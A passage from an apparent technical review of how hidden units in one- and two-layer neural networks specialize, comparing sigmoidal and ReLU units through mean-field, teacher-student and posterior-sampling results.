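The bulk cannot produce the targets alone, because its contribution to the three outputs is always a positive multiple of a₀. A single group of sigmoidal units fails for the same reason. In the ReLU version of the three-class task, the targets are (1, −½, −½), (−½, 1, −½) and (−½, −½, 1), which point 120 degrees apart. Two outliers would be enough only if the bulk supplied the third direction, because sums of positive multiples of two vectors all lie in the wedge between them. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's solution has three outliers, one for each class.

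Solving the equations numerically for 500 units and 500 examples shows how unequal the units are:

| Unit | Activation on its own class | Readout weight for its own class | Readout weights for the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier for the first class | 28.5 | 16.5 | −8.2, −8.2 |
| Outlier for either smaller class | 35.4 | 14.4 | −7.7, −6.7 |

A bulk unit has readout weights of about 0.13, −0.06 and −0.06. Its mean activation is 0.48 on the first class and 0.35 on the other two, compared with 0.40 before training. On an input from the first class, the outlier supplies 0.94 of the required output of 1, and the 497 bulk units together supply the remaining 0.06.

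The outliers also dominate the kernel. A single unit with activation 28.5 adds 28.5²/500 = 1.6 to the overlap between any two inputs from the first class, whereas the whole bulk adds about 0.2.

On a new input, an outlier's preactivation depends on the input's overlaps with the training examples of the outlier's own class. If the input is at 60 degrees to one such example and at right angles to all the others, the outlier's activation and its contribution to the output are half their usual size. At 120 degrees, the overlap is negative, so the outlier outputs zero.

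### What an output costs

A simple count of the prior's penalty helps to explain why ReLU units behave so differently from sigmoidal ones. (The count is an illustration and not part of the published derivation.) Suppose the output has to equal y on all inputs from one class, which makes up a share p of P orthogonal training inputs, and that n identical units produce this output together. If each has readout weight a and activation h on that class, then

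n·a·h/N = y

With the tightened prior, the penalty is Pa²/2 for each readout weight and z²/2 for each preactivation.

A sigmoidal activation cannot exceed 1, so each readout weight must be at least Ny/n. The penalty on the n readout weights is then

n · (P/2) · (Ny/n)² = PN²y²/(2n)

The contribution from the readout weights falls as more units share the output, but every unit that joins must also have the code. For the hard-threshold units of the earlier example, a random unit has exactly the right response to all P inputs with probability 2⁻ᴾ, which adds P ln 2 per unit to the total. The reduction from the readout weights is still so large that, for y = 1, the total is lowest when about 85 percent of the layer shares the output.

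A ReLU unit can increase its activation as well as its readout weight. Its penalty is Pa²/2 + pPh²/2, where the second term covers the pP inputs in the class. For a given product ah, this sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which means a = √p h, and it then equals P√p·ah. The product must be Ny/n, so the n units together pay

n · P√p · Ny/n = PN√p·y

and n has dropped out.

With N = P = 500, p = 1/2 and y = 1, the numbers are:

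| Activation function | Units sharing the output | Readout weight | Activation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal | 1 | 500 | 1 | 62,500,000 |
| Sigmoidal | 250 | 2 | 1 | 250,000 |
| ReLU | 1 | 18.8 | 26.6 | 177,000 |
| ReLU | 250 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 177,000 |

The sigmoidal penalties cover only the readout weights. For threshold units, adopting the code would add about 350 for one unit and 87,000 for 250 units. Saturation therefore strongly favors sharing. For ReLU units, the weight penalty is the same whether one unit or half of the layer produces the output.

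The published equations contain the same balance. For an outlier that is active on one class, with activation √N h̄ and a field of strength τ, they reduce to ā = pτh̄ and h̄ = τā. Both can hold only if τ = 1/√p, which gives ā = √p h̄, as in the count. This fixes τ and the ratio of ā to h̄, but not their size. The targets determine the size, but they constrain only the sum over all outliers with the same code, so one outlier satisfies the equations as well as ten that each contribute a tenth as much. In either case, each outlier adds zero to the network's energy E(t).

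The equations are more informative about which codes the outliers have. At τ = 1/√p, the field's pull on a unit with a one-class code exactly offsets the penalty on its weights. A unit with code 1-1-0 is pulled in two directions about 120 degrees apart, so the pulls partly cancel. If we ignore the bulk and split the unit's penalty evenly between the two classes, the combined pull offsets only 71 percent of the penalty, and the unit shrinks.

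### Fluctuations break the tie

The count uses a single set of weights for each unit, but a configuration's posterior probability also depends on how much the weights can vary around those values. This freedom differs between configurations with one outlier and those with many.

An outlier must be silent on inputs from the other classes, because its large readout weights would otherwise disturb the outputs there. Under the prior, each preactivation is negative with probability 1/2, so when the class has 250 of the 500 inputs, a unit is silent on the other 250 with probability 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁵. A bulk unit has small readout weights, so its preactivations are almost unconstrained. Each additional outlier with the same code therefore makes the configuration less probable by a factor of about 10⁷⁵, which the 500 or so ways of choosing the extra unit barely offset. Since the weight penalty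 is the same for few or many outliers, the posterior should favor the smallest number that can produce the targets. The codes of sigmoidal units are similarly improbable under the prior, but the reduction in their readout weight penalty far outweighs this.

Spreading the task over the whole layer is also unfavorable. For a network with a single output and two equally common classes with targets +1 and −1, the total cost is about 1.41PN with one outlier per class. If the layer divides into two equal groups, as threshold units do on this task, the lowest cost including fluctuations is about 1.57PN. With N = P = 500, the difference is roughly 39,000, so the divided layer is less probable by a factor of e³⁹⁰⁰⁰.

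For threshold units on this task, the single-unit energy E(a) had two valleys, one for each group. For a ReLU unit in a field of strength √2, the value that the outliers require, E(a) is lowest at a = 0, rises to 0.12 at a = 1 and 0.23 at a = 2, and levels off at ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35, so there is no second valley where a large group could settle. If the field were any stronger, the energy would eventually fall without limit as a increased, and units would grow until their output reduced the field again.

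This plateau also lets us estimate the barrier that breaks the permutation symmetry. For an outlier to change places with a bulk unit, the outlier has to shrink while the bulk unit grows, and for a time both are large. The weight penalty stays the same throughout, but both units must be silent on the other class. The barrier is therefore about 0.35P, or 173 for 500 examples, which is again a factor of 10⁷⁵. As with sigmoidal units, a larger training set makes an exchange less likely.

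### Weight decay as an L1 penalty

The product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also appears in research on weight decay. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, start from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, which every homogeneous unit shares. In a network that minimizes training error plus weight decay, a unit's incoming weights w and outgoing weights v must have the same length, since otherwise rescaling would reduce the penalty. They call this the neural balance theorem. For balanced weights,

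½(|w|² + |v|²) = |w||v|

and if the length of w is absorbed into v, all that remains is the sum of the lengths |v|, without squares. This is the group lasso, a penalty of the L1 type that statisticians use because it can set whole groups of weights exactly to zero.

Parhi and Nowak trace the result to 1998 and say that it became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) applies it to networks with several outputs, where v has one component per output, as in the three-class task. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) states the equivalence in terms of the optimum. Weight decay on both layers and a group lasso with bounded incoming weights have the same minimum value, and rescaling individual units turns the solutions of one problem into those of the other.

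Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's prior penalizes readout weights P times as strongly as incoming weights, so in their network the balance is |W| = √P|a|. The single ReLU unit in the table satisfies this, since its incoming weights have a length of 420 and √500 × 18.8 is also 420.

The contrast in the table is thus between squares and absolute values. Sigmoidal units at their upper limit can increase the output only through their readout weights. For a fixed sum of these weights, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Replacing one weight of 2 with two weights of 1 halves the squared penalty but leaves an L1 penalty unchanged.

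An L1 penalty favors few distinct directions of the incoming weights rather than few units, so it does not explain the sparse coding on its own. Replacing one unit with 250 smaller copies that have the same direction leaves the penalty unchanged. The theorems on how many units are needed are also much weaker than the prediction of three outliers. For networks with a single input and a direct linear connection to the output, Parhi and Nowak describe optimal solutions with fewer units than training examples, which allows up to 499 units for 500 examples.

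In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example of many units sharing a few directions. They trained 200 ReLU units on four data points with weight decay and no added noise, starting from large initial weights. The network fitted the data quickly, while the units' directions were still widely scattered. Over the next tens of thousands of steps, the units shrank and then gathered around a small number of directions.

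The mechanism resembles the one in the mean-field theory. Weight decay keeps the network from fitting the data perfectly, and the small error that remains acts as a field that turns the units toward particular directions. In Xu and colleagues' equations, a unit with balanced weights stops growing or shrinking at one strength of the field, which doesn't depend on the unit's size, so this condition doesn't favor one large unit over many small ones that point the same way.

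This may help explain why van Meegen and Sompolinsky found less sparse solutions when they trained ReLU networks without noise. They suspect that, without noise, the networks get stuck in local minima. Given the tie in the weight penalty, another possible reason is that noiseless training has no fluctuations to favor fewer units. *PathProx* (2022) also reports that gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions that theory predicts, and proposes a different optimization method to find them.

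### The number of outliers is put in by hand

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky assume that outliers exist rather than deriving them from a posterior that treats all units alike. They designate n units as outliers, give them weights of order √N and show that the resulting equations have a solution. This establishes that the solution is consistent, but not that it is the most probable one or that n must be 3. The evidence for three outliers comes from sampled networks.

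Comparing the energies E(t) of different solutions cannot determine the number of outliers for ReLU units, although it singles out the four-code solution for sigmoidal units. Producing a class's output contributes an energy of order NP, whereas an additional outlier with the same code adds only about P. The saddle-point approximation for the outliers keeps the terms of order NP and drops those of order P. The published equations therefore give the same energy for three outliers as for six, provided each class has at least one.

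The theory also covers only one hidden layer. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky study deeper ReLU networks numerically. For images, they leave out the bulk to make the equations tractable. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁰ assumes orthogonal inputs. If the inputs overlap, a unit's preactivations are correlated, and the probability that it is silent can be much larger or smaller.

A full derivation would start with N interchangeable units and calculate the posterior probability of every number of outliers and every assignment of codes. It would need to include all terms of order P that depend on the number of outliers. The penalty for silence is one such term, and fluctuations of the field may contribute others. A proof would have to show that these other terms do not make many outliers more probable than few. Extending the result to deeper networks would require showing that outliers in one layer remain favorable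 when the next layer adapts to them.

The closest later theory comes from Göring and colleagues, who studied noisy training on a parity task, where the target is the product of 4 of the 35 input components. In a layer of 512 ReLU units, only 9 became strongly correlated with the target. In their account, all units respond to the same remaining error, but those that happen to be better aligned with the target grow faster. As these units reduce the error, the signal to the others weakens, and weight decay dominates in those units.

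The simplest version of Göring and colleagues' mean-field theory predicts when learning begins but not this specialization, because it draws every unit from one distribution and pushes them all to align in the same average way. They then change the prior, rather than designating outliers, by giving each input component its own adjustable variance, which reduces the penalty on large weights for the relevant components. The modified theory closely matches the trained networks' test error and yields a distribution in which a few units are much more specialized than the rest. But all units share the same variances, and the theory does not explain why 9 units specialize instead of 5 or 50.

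Other recent work studies how units specialize during training. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that randomly initialized ReLU units specialize under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, when the hidden weights start small and the readout weights start at zero. The proof treats the units as effectively independent, so it leaves out the competition for the remaining error that Göring and colleagues consider essential. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that the scale of a unit's weights can determine how it specializes, even with its initial feature and its contribution to the output held fixed. In the posterior, the prior sets the balance between incoming and readout weights, so an explanation based on their initial scale can't supply the missing count of outliers.

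## Theory of when units start to differ

The theory of class codes describes networks whose units already have roles. Older work examines how many examples are needed, or how low the noise must be, before units take on roles. Most of it uses a model in which a second network supplies the labels, so the correct roles are known in advance.

### A student network and its teacher

In the soft committee machine, a network with one hidden layer, the student, learns to imitate another network of the same shape, the teacher. Each network's output is

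f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√N₀)

where N is again the number of hidden units, N₀ the number of inputs and wᵢ the vector of incoming weights of unit i. All readout weights equal 1 and never change. The teacher's weight vectors are at right angles to one another. The training set consists of P random inputs labeled with the teacher's outputs, and training turns the student's weight vectors without changing their length.

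These theories divide by √N, as the lazy regime does, but their incoming weights have to learn because the number of examples grows with the number of weights and the readout weights are not trainable. The lazy limit instead keeps the number of examples fixed as the layer widens. The theories usually assume a large layer with far more inputs than units.

A few averages, called order parameters, summarize the student's state. R is the overlap between a student unit and its own counterpart in the teacher, and S is its overlap with each of the other teacher units. An overlap of 1 means that two weight vectors coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The difference Δ = R − S measures specialization. At Δ = 0 every student unit resembles all teacher units equally, and at Δ = 1 each student unit is a copy of one teacher unit. (Which student unit ends up with which counterpart is arbitrary.)

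The soft committee machine is named after an earlier model, the committee machine, in which each hidden unit outputs yes or no and the majority determines the network's output. Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky studied broken symmetries in such networks in 1992, and Schwarze and Hertz reported a year later that large committee machines begin to generalize abruptly. In 1995 Saad and Solla studied soft committee machines trained on one example at a time. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) recounts their finding that the error stalls on a long plateau, where all student units have the same overlap with all teacher units. This state is unstable, so small initial differences between the units grow exponentially until the symmetry breaks. The plateau lasts longer when these differences are smaller.

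Later in the 1990s, physicists moved from studying the course of training to studying the distribution over networks that noisy training produces in the long run. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* found that, as the training set grows, two sigmoidal units specialize gradually, whereas three or more do so in a jump.

### Abrupt for sigmoidal units, gradual for ReLU units

In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) used the same model to study sigmoidal and ReLU units. They worked in the limit of high temperature, where a very large number of examples offsets strong noise. In this limit, only the ratio α/T matters, where T is the temperature and α = P/(N·N₀) is the number of examples per trainable weight.

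For a large layer, their formulas reduce to a function of Δ alone. The probability of a given Δ is proportional to exp(−N·N₀·f), with

f(Δ) = (α/T) ε(Δ) − ½ log(1 − Δ²)

Here ε is the generalization error, half the average squared difference between student and teacher on new inputs, and it falls as Δ rises. The second term is an entropy, which favors smaller Δ because few of the possible weight vectors lie close to any particular direction. Alignment is therefore improbable unless it lowers the error enough.

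The physicist Lev Landau introduced the practice of expanding such a function in powers of the order parameter. For small Δ this gives

Sigmoidal: f ≈ constant + ½Δ² − (α/T) Δ³/(24π) + ¼Δ⁴

ReLU: f ≈ constant + [½ − α/(4πT)] Δ² + [¼ − α/(48πT)] Δ⁴

In the ReLU case, error and entropy both contribute terms of order Δ², with opposite signs. When α/T is below 2π, the total coefficient of Δ² is positive and the minimum is at Δ = 0. Above 2π, the coefficient is negative and Δ = 0 becomes a local maximum. The Δ⁴ term is still positive there, so the new minimum moves away from zero gradually. Δ is 0.11 when α/T is one percent above the threshold and 0.33 when it is ten percent above. Physicists call such a transition continuous, and the magnetization of iron grows in the same way as it cools.

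For sigmoidal units, the error term starts at order Δ³, which is smaller than Δ² near zero, so the unspecialized state remains a local minimum however many examples there are. A second minimum appears at α/T = 61.0, where Δ is 0.6, and becomes the deeper of the two at α/T = 69.1, where Δ is 0.76. This is a first-order transition, and the unspecialized state is metastable after it. A network can stay unspecialized far beyond the point where specialization becomes more probable, just as clean water can stay liquid below 0 °C. At α/T = 69.1, the barrier between the minima is 0.028 per weight, or 14 per hidden unit in a network with 500 inputs.

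Oostwal and colleagues also solved the model for small layers:

| Hidden units | Sigmoidal: transition at α/T | ReLU: transition at α/T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7, continuous | 6.1, continuous |
| 5 | 46.6, first order | not given, continuous |
| 10 | not given, first order | 6.2, continuous |
| Very many | 69.1, first order | 6.28, continuous |

Oostwal and colleagues warn against comparing the sigmoidal and ReLU thresholds, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of how steeply to scale each activation function. The two columns therefore don't show that ReLU units need less data.

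The contrast comes from the shape of the activation functions. Each can be split into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. An unspecialized student can already reproduce the teacher's linear part, because a sum of linear functions depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Specialization can therefore improve only the fit to the curved parts. Zhou and colleagues decompose the error so that the quadratic part contributes a term in Δ², the cubic part a term in Δ³ and so on. ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2, so its curved part is symmetric about zero and has a quadratic component but no cubic one. A sigmoidal function is antisymmetric apart from a constant, so it has no quadratic component.

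The upper limit of the sigmoidal activation therefore does not make the transition abrupt, although it does make large groups of units share a code in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory. Sigmoidal and ReLU activations differ in both respects, but for separate reasons, so evidence for one difference is not evidence for the other.

Because |x| is symmetric, f is the same for Δ and −Δ in a large ReLU layer, and Oostwal and colleagues found a second solution in which student units point away from their counterparts. This solution works because max(0, x) = max(0, −x) + x. The reversed unit supplies the first term, and the rest of the layer, each unit very slightly aligned, supplies the linear term. A student unit can therefore output zero on exactly the inputs that activate its counterpart while the network's output is correct. Simulations with 4 units, 50 inputs and 4,800 examples at T = 1 started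 from weights that slightly favored one kind of solution or the other, and both kinds persisted.

### The critical data ratio

At high temperature, the errors on training and new examples are practically equal, so the high-temperature limit cannot describe a network that fits its training set closely. For lower temperatures, theorists use the replica method, which averages over random training sets by considering several copies of the student that share the same examples. The method adds a second measure of specialization, δ, which compares two independently sampled students as Δ compares the student with the teacher.

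In the late 1990s, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik carried out this calculation for large sigmoidal layers in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*. The transition is first order at every temperature, and the unspecialized state stays locally stable however large the training set is. At zero temperature, the error jumps to zero at α = 1, where there are as many examples as weights. They also trained a network with 10 hidden units and 150 inputs by stochastic gradient descent on 7,500 examples. The runs paused on plateaus, where the pairs of training and generalization error were close to the predicted curves for small learning rates.

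The corresponding calculation for ReLU came much later. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, find that units begin to specialize at

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2, with β = 1/T

Below this ratio, Δ is zero and the generalization error stays at ¼ − 1/(2π), about 0.091, whatever the temperature and the number of examples. Above it, Δ grows as the square root of α − α_c and the error falls in proportion to α − α_c. Far above it, the error approaches 1/(2αβ), the same law that holds for sigmoidal units.

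At zero temperature the critical ratio is about 0.57 examples per weight. A network with 10 units and 500 inputs has 5,000 incoming weights, so it would need about 2,850 examples. At T = 0.1 it would need about 6,000, and at T = 1 about 34,000.

The formula comes from a Landau expansion in both parameters,

f ≈ constant + c₂Δ² − c₁δ² + Δ²δ − c₃Δ⁴, with c₂ = 1 − α/[2π(T + 0.091)]

The transition occurs where c₂ changes sign, at α_c = 2π(T + 0.091), which is equivalent to the formula above. The 0.091 is the plateau error, the part of the error that remains because an unspecialized student cannot reproduce the target. It raises the threshold as much as the same amount of added noise would, so the threshold stays above zero even as the temperature falls to zero. Choosing the best δ for each Δ leaves a Δ⁴ term with the positive coefficient 1/(4c₁) − c₃, so the transition is continuous.

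### A disagreement at low temperature

In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden-layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) studied nearly the same model, but with weight decay instead of fixed-length weight vectors. Their sigmoidal networks jump to a specialized state at every temperature. Their ReLU networks specialize gradually at T = 0.1, in agreement with Afanah and Rosenow, but jump to a specialized state when the temperature is close to zero.

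They also describe a third kind of solution, which they call memorization. Here δ is positive because two students that share a training set develop matching units, but Δ is zero because these units don't resemble the teacher's. The permutation symmetry is broken, yet the network predicts new inputs poorly. At low temperature and with weak weight decay, this solution replaces the unspecialized one before there are enough examples for specialization.

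Afanah and Rosenow's expansion suggests that the two accounts diverge at zero temperature. At the threshold, their coefficient c₁ is 0.26 for T = 0.1, 0.05 for T = 0.01, and exactly 0 for T = 0. When c₁ is zero, δ can grow without Δ, as it does in memorization. The square-root law also breaks down there, because its prefactor contains c₁. Zero temperature is therefore a borderline case even in the theory with a continuous transition, and the difference between weight decay and fixed lengths may be enough to change the result. Both calculations also assume that all pairs of copies are alike (replica symmetry), and Afanah and Rosenow leave open whether this holds.

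The order of the transition made little difference to ordinary training. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues used gradient descent from random weights to train networks with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs. The networks reached the specialized solution only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU units and 2.5 for sigmoidal units, both well above the predicted thresholds. These figures come from single runs on one data set, so the small gap between them means little.

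### When the layer is as wide as the input

If the number of units grows in proportion to the number of inputs, learning has an intermediate stage. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), a student with too little data to specialize learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, using combinations of the teacher's features without separating them. Individual student units align with teacher units only above a critical amount of data.

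Zhou and colleagues find the same sequence with stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. The student first learns the linear part of the teacher and then the quadratic part. The quadratic part depends on the weights only through the matrix WᵀW, which stays the same if each student unit is a different mixture of all the teacher units. The error can therefore fall considerably before any student unit specializes to one teacher unit.

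The narrower models of ReLU networks assume that a student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit but one, which excludes student units that align with a mixture of teacher units. But to order Δ², a suitable mixture lowers the error as much as alignment with a single teacher unit does, and it reduces the entropy by the same amount. Only the smaller Δ⁴ term favors alignment with a single unit, so the units' tendency to take separate roles is weak just above the threshold.

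In the wide networks, specialization is driven by the first nonzero term of the activation function beyond the quadratic one. This term is cubic for tanh, a common sigmoidal function, and of degree four for ReLU. With the learning rate as high as the noise allows, the number of examples needed grows roughly as N³ for tanh and N⁴ for ReLU, apart from logarithmic factors, so ReLU units take longer to specialize in very wide layers. At a fixed learning rate the predicted powers are lower, and simulations with up to 560 units agreed with them.

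The activation function also affects how units specialize. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, each ReLU unit ended up aligned with a teacher unit or reversed. Because all readout weights were fixed at the same positive value, the reversed units kept the network's error from reaching zero. Some tanh units temporarily paired off in opposite directions, so that their outputs canceled, but each eventually aligned with its own teacher unit.

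### Surplus units

When the student and teacher have the same number of hidden units, each student unit can match a different teacher unit. If the student has more units, several can match the same teacher unit, or some can go unused. Zhou and colleagues find that even at equal width, several student units temporarily align with the same teacher unit early in training. They cite Goldt and colleagues (2019), Tian (2020), and Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2022) for similar many-to-one patterns in oversized students. These patterns are the closest counterpart in this literature to a redundant group.

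Whether units can keep sharing a role depends on the readout weights. In the soft committee machine these weights are fixed, so two exact copies of a teacher unit contribute twice what they should, and permanent sharing causes an error. If the readout weights can change, each copy can supply half of the contribution. The penalty on squared readout weights then favors sharing among sigmoidal units, by the count given earlier for class codes. For ReLU units, the total weight penalty is the same whether one unit or many produce the contribution.

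Adding units is not enough to extend the matched theories to this case. Oostwal and colleagues named students larger than their teachers as a subject for later work, and seven years later Zhou and colleagues list mismatched networks as an important next step for their own work.

### Onset and specialization on a parity task

Göring and colleagues use no teacher network. They study the sparse parity task described earlier, in which 4 of the 35 inputs are relevant, and ask how much of the trained networks' behavior can be predicted by a theory with one distribution for all units. Their order parameter m is the overlap between the network's average output and the target, and ranges from 0 (no learning) to 1 (a perfect match).

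The simple mean-field theory roughly predicts the onset. In both the theory and the trained networks, m stays at zero up to a critical number of examples and then rises abruptly, whereas a theory with fixed random features predicts only a smooth rise. After the onset, however, the error of the trained networks falls much faster than the mean-field theory predicts. With 100 examples, no unit was noticeably tied to the target. With 1,000, a few units had become strongly tied to it, but most still had no noticeable tie.

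The simple theory omits the competition between units to reduce the remaining error, in which an early lead reinforces itself. Göring and colleagues call this process input feature selection because the lead appears as large weights on the four relevant inputs.

In the modified theory, the prior variance of each input component adapts. With 512 units, this variance is very close to the mean square of the units' current weights on that component. This creates a feedback loop. If the weights on a relevant input grow, its prior variance grows, which weakens the penalty on those weights and lets them grow further. The weights on an irrelevant input stay small, so the penalty on them increases.

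The change also affects how much noise learning can tolerate. With unlimited data and k relevant inputs out of d, the critical noise variance is proportional to 1/√(dk) in the simple theory and to 1/√k in the modified one. Adding irrelevant inputs until d rose from 35 to 3,500 would make the critical variance ten times smaller in the simple theory but would not change it in the modified one. The proof assumes that the relevant weights are already slightly larger than the others, so it shows how the loop amplifies a difference but not how the difference begins.

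Since all units share the variances, the loop selects inputs rather than units. A few units can still specialize, because a ReLU unit is strongly correlated with the product only if its weights on all four relevant inputs are large. To illustrate roughly, if these weights were independent Gaussian variables, all four would exceed one standard deviation in magnitude in about 1 percent of units, or about 5 out of 512.

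Units drawn from one distribution can therefore still specialize, as the separate peaks in the class-code theory for sigmoidal units also show. In the theory for ReLU units, however, the outliers do not come from the common distribution. Widening the layer could show which description fits the parity network better. If the 9 specialized units among the 512 belong to the tail of a common distribution that changes little with width, a layer of 1,024 units should contain about 18. If they are outliers in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's sense, the number should stay near 9.

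### From teacher units to class codes

Specialization has an exact meaning when the teacher's units are fixed, because we can check which teacher unit a student unit has come to resemble. Theorists can also calculate how much data is needed for specialization and whether the network can get trapped in an unspecialized state. These results support the idea that training can break the permutation symmetry and that the activation function affects how this happens.

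They explain much less about the form of the grouping. The soft committee machine has a single output and no classes, so a unit's code is undefined. Its units can neither grow into outliers nor fade into an inactive bulk, because their weight vectors have a fixed length and their readout weights are all 1. With a matched teacher, full specialization means one student unit per teacher unit, so the model's setup rules out both redundant and sparse coding.

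The amounts of data also differ greatly. The three-class task has 500 examples for 500 × 520 incoming weights, or about 0.002 per weight. The threshold of 0.57 would correspond to some 148,000 examples, roughly 300 times as many, though this comparison is rough because the formula for the threshold does not cover a layer about as wide as its input. The results are compatible because specialization toward a teacher requires enough data to determine the directions of the teacher's weight vectors. With random labels there are no such directions to find, and a class code describes only how a unit responds to the training examples. Among the solutions of the teacher-student models, memorization is the most similar, since the units take on distinct roles that are determined by the training set and correspond to nothing in the rule behind the labels.

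## Experiments that sample trained networks on three-class tasks

The mean-field theory describes typical networks under the weight posterior, so the most direct test is to sample networks from that posterior and examine their hidden units. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky did this for the random-label task with three classes and for small sets of images. They also used the samples to study questions the theory leaves open, including how many ReLU outliers there are and how deeper ReLU networks behave.

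### Drawing networks from the posterior

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky used the no-U-turn sampler, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method treats the full set of weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior probability. Each round starts with a push in a random direction, after which the particle coasts without friction until it starts to double back. Its final position becomes the next sample, unless a check for numerical error returns it to where the round began. After enough rounds, networks are sampled in proportion to their posterior probability.

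The sampler keeps moving among networks that fit the data about equally well, so it shows which properties of a unit last and which change. Sampling takes a lot of computation. A network with 500 hidden units and 520 inputs has 261,500 weights on the three-class task, and each small step of the particle requires the gradient of the loss on every training example. This is probably why most of the experiments are small, with 500 units and 500 examples for random labels, and 100 units and 100 examples for images. Except in runs that vary the temperature, it is set to 0.0001, which keeps typical output errors below 0.001.

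The preprint reports no convergence checks, such as a comparison of several independent runs, so the argument that last-layer units are frozen rather than changing slowly depends partly on the calculated barriers. Langevin dynamics, a different algorithm, reaches the same schemes from random starting weights.

### Four groups of sigmoidal units

On the random-label task, with a target of ½ for the incorrect classes, the sampled sigmoidal networks had four codes. Most units had 1-1-0, 1-0-1 or 0-1-1, and a small fraction had 1-1-1. The readout weights matched the codes. For example, a unit with code 1-1-0 had positive weights for the first two classes and a negative one for the third.

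The readout weights for the first class fell into three peaks. Codes 1-1-0 and 1-0-1 share a peak because the second and third classes are interchangeable, and the small middle peak belongs to 1-1-1. The theory, with a correction for the finite number of examples, closely matches all three peaks. This agreement matters because the saddle-point step behind the sigmoidal predictions has no independent justification.

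Separate peaks show that the units form groups, but the evidence for broken symmetry comes from following single units from sample to sample. In linear networks, a single unit's readout weight varied over the layer's whole range. In sigmoidal networks, each unit that van Meegen and Sompolinsky followed stayed within one peak, though its activations still fluctuated around their mean, as the theory predicts for any network size.

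The sampled networks thus had the four-code scheme that the theory predicts, not one of the three-code alternatives. A rough illustrative calculation, which assumes that units are fully on or off and treats the classes alike, suggests that the extra group, 1-1-1, reduces the penalty on readout weights. If the three two-class codes divide the layer equally, the readout vectors need a mean squared length of at least 4.5 to produce the targets. If a fifth of the units switch to 1-1-1, the minimum falls to about 4.3, because those units can supply the part of the output common to all classes.

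### Changing the targets and the temperature

The set of codes depends on a detail that has nothing to do with which answer is correct. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky kept the target for the correct class at 1 and raised the target for the incorrect classes in steps:

| Target for incorrect classes | Codes in the sampled network |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
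| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

The two smaller classes lose their single-class codes slightly before the largest class does. The number of codes falls from six to three and then rises again. Coding is redundant throughout, so the target affects which groups exist but not whether the layer divides into groups.

The rough penalty count partly matches these results. It predicts that the 1-1-1 code becomes worthwhile at a target of about 0.34, while the sampled networks acquired it somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. But it never favors the single-class codes over the two-class ones. The single-class codes presumably persist at low targets because the classes are unequal in size and real sigmoidal units don't saturate completely, which the count leaves out.

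Codes appear only below a critical temperature. With the target at 0.5, the distribution of readout weights had a single peak at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.08, and there was no code. At 0.07 the distribution had several peaks, and some units had codes. At 0.01 the coding scheme was the same as at 0.0001. The critical temperature for this task therefore lies between 0.07 and 0.08.

Above this temperature, the units form a single group, which can't fit the labels, so the codes and a good fit must appear together. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tried too few temperatures to show whether the change is gradual or a jump, like the onset of specialization in large sigmoidal committee machines.

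### Three units out of 500

In the ReLU network, with a target of −½ for the incorrect classes, three of the 500 units were outliers, one for each class, and the other 497 formed a bulk that largely did not distinguish between the classes. None of the readout weights, in the outliers or the bulk, changed during sampling.

The distribution of readout weights agrees with the theory here too, but the number of outliers is more informative because the theory assumes it. The sampled network had 500 interchangeable units, none designated as outliers in advance, and three of them became outliers.

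Three outliers also emerged when van Meegen and Sompolinsky ran Langevin dynamics on a network with 100 units and 100 examples. The layer five times as wide had the same number, which is evidence against the outliers being just the tail of a common distribution. However, these are only two sizes, and the number of examples changed along with the width. All the ReLU results on this task involve three classes, so whether ten classes would produce ten outliers remains untested.

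### A second hidden layer

In a network with two hidden layers of 500 sigmoidal units, both layers had redundant codes, but only those in the second layer were permanent. In the first layer, the groups were equally clear in the first and last samples of the run but had different members. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky recovered the pattern of the first sample by reordering the units in the last. The same thing happened in a smaller network trained on digits.

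A snapshot of the first layer would not show any of this, because at each moment its units look as specialized as those in the second layer.

ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each and 100 training examples had three outliers in each layer, one per class. No outlier changed its code or swapped roles with a bulk unit, even in the first layer. The bulk units in the first layer did not respond to the classes. Those in the second layer responded weakly, whereas the bulk units in the network with one hidden layer hardly responded at all. The second layer's code is therefore only approximately sparse.

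### From random weights to a coding scheme

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also tracked networks from the start of training. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and were trained on 100 examples with random labels. They drew the initial weights from the prior. Some runs used Langevin dynamics, and others followed the same gradient, including the prior's term, without noise.

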